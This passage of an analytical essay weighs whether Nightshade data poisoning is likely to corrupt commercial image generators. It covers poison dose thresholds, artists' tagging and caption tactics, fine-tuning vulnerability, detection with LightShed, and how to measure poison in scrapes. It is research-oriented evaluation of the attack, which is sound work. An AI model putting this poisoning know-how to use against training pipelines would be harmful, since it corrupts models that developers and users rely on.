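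Download counts are a poor measure of how many poisoned pictures reach a training set, because one person may download several versions and another may never post a treated picture. Even if each of two million downloads led to ten treated pictures online and a developer scraped all of them, those 20 million pictures would make up 0.7% of a collection of 3 billion. If they showed the same mixture of subjects as the rest, about 0.7% of the dog pictures would be poisoned, well short of the 2% needed to poison the small model trained from scratch. The experiments also used one destination concept for each word, so the 2% figure would apply only if independent users chose the same one.

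However, artists don't post the same mixture of subjects as the rest of the web, so the share of poisoned images could be much higher for words such as "fantasy" or "dragon" than for "dog". It would also take far fewer poisoned images to corrupt a finished model that a company updates with newly scraped art than to corrupt one trained from scratch. The attack also depends on whether the targeted word reaches the model. Nightshade users choose a tag for each picture, and DailyAI advises artists to repeat it in the caption or nearby text. A developer who rewrites the captions discards that text, though the new caption will often contain the same word.

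Developers' documents don't establish how much poison gets through. If the Microsoft team listed no poison check for *Lens*, it may have considered the risk negligible, may not have thought of it, or may have left a security measure out of a public report. LightShed's project page mentions that in 2025 OpenAI began blocking some requests for the styles of living artists, but this limit on requests isn't evidence either way about poisoned training data.

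Shan et al. and Ding et al. measured failures only in models they had poisoned themselves. Their experiments show that the attack can work in certain conditions, but not that pictures posted by artists have damaged a commercial generator. A generator that draws good dogs would not show that Nightshade fails either, because its developer might have collected the pictures before Nightshade existed, filtered the poison out or received too little of it to matter. Damage could also be easy to miss, because a company that finds in testing that a new model draws one word badly can go back to an earlier version without telling anyone.

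To show that Nightshade fails, we would need a model known to have trained on enough Nightshade pictures without learning the false association. The 2024 retest with 40 pictures per concept is a mild example, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 still drew most of the poisoned concepts correctly, but we can infer little from it about larger doses. We don't know how much poison the training data of deployed models contains. Someone could estimate this by running a detector as accurate as LightShed on a recent public scrape and counting the treated pictures for each word. If more than a few per cent of the pictures for some words were treated, testing those words on generators trained on that scrape would be informative whatever the outcome. If no word had that many, we could learn nothing about whether the poison works from the generators' good behaviour.
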